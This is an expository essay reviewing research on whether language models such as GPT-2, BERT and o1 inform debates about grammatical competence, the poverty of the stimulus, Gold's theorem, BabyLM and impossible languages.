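Psychologists also use surprisal to predict how long people take to read each word. According to a 2022 study that Millière cites, the smallest version of GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3 did, although GPT-3 predicts text better. Past a certain point, then, improvements in predicting text can make a model worse at predicting reading times.

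In 2020, Manning and colleagues examined BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how much each word contributes to the processing of another, and checked whether they linked words as a grammatical analysis would. The best single head matched 34.5% of the links, compared with 26.3% for a baseline that ignores the content of the sentence. Some heads did much better on one relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. BERT therefore seems to spread its grammatical information over many specialised heads.

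### Meaning and conversation

According to the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Someone who knows *jump*, *walk* and *walk twice* can therefore immediately understand *jump twice*. In 2018 Lake and Baroni tested this with SCAN, a set of artificial commands paired with actions, in which *jump twice* becomes JUMP JUMP. Their networks got over 99% of new commands right when the test commands were a random sample, but at best about 21% when the test commands were longer than any in training.

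Transformers have since done much better on such tests. Millière attributes the improvement to changes in design, more varied training examples, and training on many related tasks instead of one. These results undermine the old claim that neural networks can't combine known parts systematically. They are weaker evidence about commercial LLMs, because researchers built or trained many of the successful networks specifically to generalise in this way.

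Nefdt himself has suggested that word meaning works differently in machines. In *Are machines radically contextualist?* (2023), he argued that meaning in machines is best understood as radically contextualist, that is, dependent on context throughout. A Transformer does compute a different list of numbers for *bank* in every sentence. This complicates the appeal to compositionality, which is easiest to state when words have fixed meanings.

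For conversation, Ladyman and Nefdt rely mainly on tests of "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In a typical false-belief task, someone puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, someone else moves it to a cupboard, and the test-taker must say where the first person will look for it. In 2024 Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 such tasks, each with several control versions. Another team found that GPT models did well on most theory-of-mind tests but were poor at recognising when a speaker had unwittingly said something offensive. The team attributed the poor result to excessive caution about committing to an answer. A third team found that GPT models outperformed children aged seven to ten.

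The models' training text may have included similar stories, as Ladyman and Nefdt acknowledge. Even without that problem, these results would not count against Dupre. Generative linguists usually distinguish the ability to work out what others believe from grammatical competence, so a model could have the first without the second.

### Asking models to do linguistics

More recent studies ask models to analyse sentences as a linguist would. In *Large linguistic models* (2023, revised 2025), Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes gave four models 120 new problems. Three graduate students in linguistics graded every answer by majority vote. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did far better than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 on the hardest tasks.

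| Task (30 problems each) | o1 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the structures of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Draw a sentence with phrases inside similar phrases | 87% | about 36% |
| Mark where a moved word came from | 93% | 20% to 27% |
| Say where a sound rule applies in an invented language | 63% | less than 14% |

For *Eliza wanted her cast out*, o1 drew one structure in which Eliza wants a medical cast removed and another in which she wants a woman expelled. It also added another clause to *The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented*, producing the grammatical but very hard to read *The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented*.

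In the third task, o1 marked the unpronounced positions that Dupre said would be invisible to a system trained on text, which seems to contradict him directly. But o1's training text almost certainly included linguistics textbooks, and Beguš and colleagues say it must have included examples of such analyses. The test sentences were new, so o1 could not have memorised the answers, but it could have learned the method. Linguistics students learn that method too, whereas Dupre means a competence that every speaker has, including those who have never studied linguistics.

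Beguš told Pohl, a writer at UC Berkeley, that the models now have "one of the rare things that we thought was human-only". That fairly describes the ability to analyse language, but it doesn't follow that o1 uses the same structures when it writes an ordinary sentence.

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, reached a much more negative conclusion about o3-mini-high, a later but smaller OpenAI model. When they asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it gave *Who did who see?*, which is acceptable when the speaker wants to know both who saw and who was seen. In another test it rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences but also three of the five grammatical ones. It rated only one of ten borderline sentences "partially acceptable".

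Some of these failures are real mistakes, but the title claims more than the study shows. For example, the model rejected the grammatical sentence *Jimmy expected himself to win Saul*, which makes sense only if Saul is a prize, such as a pet. Many people would probably reject it too. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that they had no human scores for comparison.

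Asking a model about grammar can also hide what it has learned. Millière describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3 models did poorly when researchers asked them whether sentences were grammatical. Another team then paired each of the same sentences with a close counterpart and compared the probabilities that models gave the two. The models scored at or near the maximum on most constructions. The main exception was clauses nested in the middle of other clauses, where people also do little better than chance.

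Comparisons with people have been unfair in other ways. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that a large version of GPT-2 did worse than chance on nested sentences such as *The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are…* But the people in the earlier experiment used for comparison had received examples and feedback. When Lampinen gave the model Chinchilla a few examples in 2023, it did better than people even on the hardest sentences.

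These cases give some support to Ladyman and Nefdt's suggestion that LLMs may have a competence-performance distinction of their own. Critics who excuse human errors as performance should at least check whether a model's errors have a similar explanation. OpenAI has released much stronger models since o1 and o3-mini, so neither study shows what the best current models can do.

### Changing a network from the inside

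Behavioural tests can't show how a network gets its answers. A common next step is to train a small program, called a probe, to read a grammatical property from the network's internal activity. But a probe can find information that the network never uses. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues removed information about parts of speech and other properties from a network's activity. They found that removing information a probe could easily read sometimes made little difference to the network's predictions.

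Interventions avoid this problem by changing the network's activity and observing the effect. Millière sets out three conditions for saying that a network represents a feature such as grammatical number. Its activity must carry information about the feature, the network must use that information, and the information must sometimes be wrong. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues took sentences on which an LSTM had made agreement errors and shifted its activity slightly towards what a probe associated with the correct number. The network then made fewer errors, which suggests that it had represented the number wrongly. In 2022 another team erased number information from BERT, and the model's agreement got worse.

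In 2024 Marks and colleagues traced the whole procedure that a small Transformer, with 70 million parameters, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 components accounted for much of this behaviour. Early components detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of an intervening phrase. The network then carries the subject's number to the end of that phrase, where later components use it to make the matching verb more probable. The components that handled different kinds of intervening phrase overlapped considerably, so the procedure is fairly general. This is much better evidence of grammatical structure than a high test score, because it shows that the network uses the subject's number and the phrase's boundaries.

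Dupre had already considered whether examining a network's internal workings would help. In *Mikhail wants to read regularly*, Mikhail does both the wanting and the reading. In *Mikhail seems to read regularly*, he does only the reading. Linguists disagree about whether speakers form these sentences with the same operation. Researchers could find out whether a network uses the same operation for both, but Dupre replies that people may do it differently. He is right that the result would not settle how people form the sentences, but it could still show that one operation is enough to produce both patterns, which would weaken any argument that speakers must have two.

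How much language models can show about competence depends on how far competence differs from performance. Millière points out that generative linguists justify a sharp distinction between the two partly by claiming that nobody could learn a grammar from exposure alone. If language models undermine that claim, they also weaken one reason for drawing the distinction so sharply.

In *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, Carchidi (2024) defends the distinction on other grounds. People's circumstances don't cause what they say, yet what they say is endlessly varied and usually appropriate. Generative linguists doubt that any science can explain this freedom, so they study the system that makes it possible. That is a good reason to study competence separately from its use, but not to think that a record of its use would reveal little about it.

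## Whether language models bear on innateness and language learning

The claim that nobody could learn a grammar from exposure alone rests on the poverty of the stimulus, and the standard example is the English yes-no question. A child hears *The dog is hungry* and *Is the dog hungry?* At least two rules fit the pair:

- The linear rule moves the first *is* in the sentence to the front.
- The structural rule moves the *is* of the main clause to the front.

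The rules give the same question for every sentence with a single *is*, but different questions for *The dog that is barking is hungry*. The linear rule produces *Is the dog that barking is hungry?* and the structural rule produces *Is the dog that is barking hungry?* Children settle on the structural rule, although generative linguists say children rarely hear the questions that would rule out the linear one. Millière notes that there is still disagreement about how poor the stimulus is.

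Whatever steers children to the structural rule is an inductive bias. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes such a bias as a prior over functions, meaning that the learner favours some of the many functions that fit the data. For the two question rules, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(structural | data) / P(linear | data) = [P(data | structural) / P(data | linear)] × [P(structural) / P(linear)]

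If a child has heard only simple questions, both rules explain them equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1. A child who starts out favouring the structural rule by 9 to 1 will still favour it by 9 to 1 after a million simple questions. One question like *Is the dog that is barking hungry?* would decide between the rules, unless she took it for a speech error.

Every learner that generalizes beyond its data has some bias. Nativists and their opponents disagree about whether the human bias is specific to language, and whether it excludes some grammars or only makes them less likely to be learned.

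### What Gold proved

Many linguists have taken E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem as proof that the bias must be inborn. Gold imagined a learner that receives the sentences of a language one at a time, is never told which strings are ungrammatical, and guesses a grammar after each sentence. The learner succeeds if it eventually reaches the right grammar and never abandons it. Gold proved that for some classes of languages, no learner can succeed on every language in the class.

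Suppose language L₁ contains only the string *a*, L₂ contains *a* and *aa*, L₃ adds *aaa*, and so on, while L∞ contains every string of *a*s. Suppose also that a learner can identify all the finite languages. A teacher repeats *a* until the learner guesses L₁, then adds *aa* until it guesses L₂, and continues in this way. Every sentence the teacher presents belongs to L∞, but the learner changes its guess forever and never settles on L∞. If the learner only has to identify the finite languages, it can always succeed by guessing the smallest language that contains everything it has heard.

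The theorem concerns classes of languages, because any single language is trivially learnable by a learner that always guesses it. Ladyman and Nefdt make a similar point in a footnote, but in the main text they say the general idea is that no learner can learn a language from its sentences alone, which is too strong. The theorem shows that a learner needs some restriction on the languages it considers, or some other kind of information, but it doesn't show that the restriction must be specific to language. Ladyman and Nefdt also cite the linguist Lisa Pearl, who objects that children receive more information than a bare list of sentences.

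### Dual optimization

If every learner has biases, an LLM's success counts against nativism only if its own biases were not shaped to suit language. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, argue that they were. They distinguish several things that people might mean by a "general learner":

- a learner with no biases, which cannot exist
- a learner that can acquire any language given enough training, though perhaps some much more easily than others
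- a "vanilla" learner, which a researcher could take off the shelf without considering what it is good at
- a domain-general learner, which learns language in the same way as everything else

Chemla and Nefdt mainly argue that LLMs are not vanilla learners, because two processes have optimized them. Training adjusts the weights of a single network, and developers try many designs, keep those that perform best, and modify them further. The resulting models are therefore not a random sample of possible learners. Chemla and Nefdt estimate that labs have tested millions of models over a few decades, but this figure is very rough and must include many models that nobody would now call LLMs.

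Suppose only one network design in a hundred would choose the structural rule for questions, and a lab tests a thousand designs and publishes the ten or so that do. Anyone who sees only the published networks might conclude that the data alone lead a learner to the structural rule.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, contribute to this selection. Officially they only measure finished models, but when researchers show that models fail on some construction, developers favour later models that handle it. The benchmark thus becomes a hidden training goal. Chemla and Nefdt compare this to publication bias in psychology, where journals prefer positive results.

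They also reject the idea that LLMs must be domain-general because one network can handle many tasks. A larger network could contain one network that is good at language, another that is good at images, and a switch that sends each input to the right one. This would be a single network with two separate modules, and modern LLMs are big enough to contain such an arrangement.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a single network that there are no modules, but it does little to support nativism, which concerns what a learner has before it learns. Engineers normally start training from random weights, so any language module in an LLM would have formed during training.

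Piantadosi argues that LLMs succeed without built-in grammar. Chemla and Nefdt answer that the models learned with biases that people had tailored to the task. To find out how strong human biases are, researchers would have to sample learners at random from those with no specific bias for language, and show that they learn as people do from the same input. Chemla and Nefdt know of no attempt to do this.

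Their argument defeats the broad conclusion that learning a language takes little bias, but it is weaker against narrower conclusions. Suppose a network with no built-in principle for *herself* learned to use the word correctly from the amount of language a child hears. That would show that a learner doesn't need the principle built in, even if the lab had discarded many failed designs first. Selecting among designs might have given the network an equivalent bias indirectly, but someone would have to show that it had. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the biases of these networks don't limit them to learning language.

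### Child-sized training

Commercial LLMs don't meet the condition about the amount of language. Millière estimates that their training text exceeds a child's input by four to five orders of magnitude. Estimates of a child's input range from 1 to 3,300 hours of speech a year, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as input.

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, participants train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter by early adolescence, or on at most 10 million. In the first contest, the best model trained on 100 million words scored only about 3% below people on BLiMP, the collection of paired sentences whose agreement items Kodner and colleagues criticised. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

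Recent scores are less impressive. The organisers' GPT-2 baseline for 2026 gets 74.7% on BLiMP, where guessing would get 50%. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports 78.2% for networks that learn how to split words into pieces. These scores are only loosely comparable with those from 2023, because the first contest, held that year, set no limit on how many times networks could reread their text, while the current rules allow at most ten passes.

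Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object to even ten passes through the training data, because a child hears each sentence only once, whereas a network that reads 100 million words ten times gets a billion words of practice. They also found that only 58% of a recent BabyLM corpus was transcribed speech, and that one winning model had trained on no speech addressed to children. They conclude that models trained on realistic data generally do worse than people on tests of syntax. Wilcox et al. (2025) are more positive about the first BabyLM contest. They say networks can learn robust generalisations from a human-scale dataset, though not yet by cognitively plausible mechanisms.

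The evidence on yes-no questions is mixed. In 2023 Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on 9.6 million words of conversation with children. Neither type learned the structural rule, and both tended to rely on word order or on particular words. A nativist would predict this result. But in the same year Mueller and Linzen found that five million words of simple, child-directed speech gave Transformers a stronger preference for structural rules than up to a billion words of Wikipedia or web text. Futrell and Mahowald cite a pair of studies in which networks trained on the same sentences learned a linear rule for questions under one training objective and the structural rule under another.

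Failures are also weaker evidence than successes, as Millière explains. Children can see what people are talking about and can ask questions, so when a text-only network fails where they succeed, the reason may be unrelated to inborn grammar.

A more direct method is to delete the relevant evidence and see whether a network learns the pattern anyway. Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase like *a beautiful five days* from a 100-million-word corpus, and networks trained on the rest still generalised to new examples, probably by drawing on related phrases. This shows that a learner can acquire a pattern it has never encountered. But this construction is minor, and nativists care more about principles such as island constraints. In a 2023 study, networks trained on 90 million words learned most of these constraints, but the study did not remove the relevant evidence from the training data.

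### Impossible languages

A language model can also fail as a model of a child by learning too much. In 2023 Andrea Moro and colleagues wrote that LLMs learn impossible grammars "just as well as human grammars". The rules of their impossible grammars depend on the position of words in a sequence, such as a rule that places *not* after the third word whatever the structure of the sentence.

The evidence about people is less clear than the word "impossible" suggests. In 1993 Smith and colleagues found that neither a gifted polyglot nor ordinary adults could master rules of this kind in an invented language. But in 2003 Musso and colleagues taught German speakers altered versions of Italian and Japanese, and the learners mastered both the natural and the unnatural rules. They responded more slowly to the unnatural rules, and as they got better at them, activity fell in Broca's area, a brain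 region linked to grammar. Raising children on an impossible language would settle the question, but *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) notes that this would be deeply unethical.

The *New York Times* essay by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull linked to only one experiment on neural networks, Mitchell and Bowers's *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (2020). Mitchell and Bowers trained LSTMs on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia, either unchanged or altered from a random point in each sentence, and tested whether the networks correctly chose a singular or plural verb.

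| Training text | Agreement accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 79.3% |
| Rest of the sentence reversed | 79.3% |
| One word inserted 23 times | 73.2% |
| Rest of the vocabulary swapped by a fixed code | 75.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But the standard errors were 2.5 points for ordinary English and 4.6 for the repeated word, so a gap of less than about ten points would not have been significant. The experiment also measured only final accuracy on one task, so it gives little evidence about which language was easier to learn.

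Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, measured learning over time. They trained GPT-2 small from scratch on altered versions of the BabyLM text, with five runs per language, and tested each network on 10,000 sentences. Their measure was perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal. A network that gives 20 words equal probability has a perplexity of 20. Ordinary English was easier to learn than every altered version. Random shuffling was the hardest, followed by shuffles that used a fixed order for each sentence length, while reversed sentences were much closer to English in difficulty.

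Counting rules made very little difference to perplexity. In one of these languages, a marker for the verb's number comes four words after the verb, as in *They clean his very messy bookshelf PLURAL*. The networks learned where to expect the marker, but less well than when it came directly after the verb. They were therefore biased towards the natural rule but could learn the other one.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that any learner would struggle with the difficult languages, because they were either random or many languages at once, one for each sentence length. They say the networks learned several of the others almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the 2024 study, answer that every altered version was harder to learn than English. Both descriptions are accurate, but the small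 gaps matter more here because some of them are for languages with the counting rules that Moro had in mind.

Larger models have narrower gaps. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, report how much each alteration raises perplexity:

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle by sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
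| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |

This support for Moro is weaker than it appears, because Jia and colleagues fine-tuned large models that had already been trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text. Their results show that a model trained on English can adapt to a distorted version of it, which is different from learning the distorted version from scratch. Their 33% for GPT-2 on the late marker is also hard to reconcile with the minimal difference that Kallini and colleagues found, so the training set-up evidently matters.

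Results from other languages are worse for the view that LLMs share our preferences. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) trained GPT-2 from scratch on nine languages and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). This test counts tiny differences the same as large ones, and one alteration only swapped the first and third words of each sentence. Still, a robust preference should have shown up more often. *Anything Goes?* (2025) likewise reports that learning behaviour doesn't separate real languages as a group from impossible ones.

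Chemla, who worked on that study, also wrote a paper with Nefdt, and the result is awkward for their joint paper. Chemla and Nefdt had said that nobody should be surprised if LLMs prefer possible languages, since developers had selected them for learning such languages. If GPT-2 has no such preference, then either selection did not tailor its biases very closely to human grammar or ease of learning is a poor measure of those biases.

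Chemla and Nefdt add that LLMs learn something impossible even from ordinary English. Researchers can search for nonsense strings that prompt a model to name a country's capital more reliably than the English phrase *The capital city of* does. Chemla and Nefdt call this a "secret language" that no human learner would acquire along with English. The examples show that LLMs respond to input very differently from people. But a string can prompt the right answer without being a sentence of the language the model has learned to predict, because the model might assign that string a very low probability.

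### Whether Nefdt's two papers agree

In 2024, Nefdt and Chemla wrote that LLMs give no good grounds for dismissing arguments from the poverty of the stimulus. In 2026, Ladyman and Nefdt wrote that the classic versions of these arguments "don't get off the ground" once a learner has certain weak biases, and that LLMs inherit such biases. The bias they have in mind, taken from Lappin and Shieber (2007), is an expectation that words fall into classes whose members have similar distributions.

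A bias can be both weak and tailored to language, so the two papers may not disagree about the biases of LLMs, although they seem to. A learner that favours the structural rule by 9 to 1 has a weak bias, because one clear counterexample would overturn it. Developers might still have selected that learner because it favours the structural rule, which would make the bias tailored to language too. This is compatible with Futrell and Mahowald's view that LLMs are evidence against biases that are narrowly linguistic and absolute, but not against innate biases in general.

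The papers do conflict over the poverty of the stimulus, and the 2024 paper is more convincing on this point. Ladyman and Nefdt themselves concede that LLMs train on far more text than anyone could hear in several lifetimes, so the models' success can't show that a weak bias is enough for a child. Their milder conclusions still hold, namely that LLMs can be "decent" models of learning under idealised conditions, and that the models' success is a reason to ask nativists exactly which principles must be inborn and why.

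Smaller networks could provide better evidence, but BabyLM is a contest, so it singles out the networks that perform best. Research on impossible languages may also start selecting for success. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* proposes refining network designs until they separate the two kinds of language better, and *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) already describes a way of initialising a network that is meant to favour structures like those of human language. Such work can show which biases would be sufficient, but a network designed to prefer human languages can't show that the preference would arise without that design. To show that, researchers would have to choose a wide range of designs in advance, train them all on the same ten million words, and report both how many learn to ask *Is the dog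 that is barking hungry?* and every design that fails.
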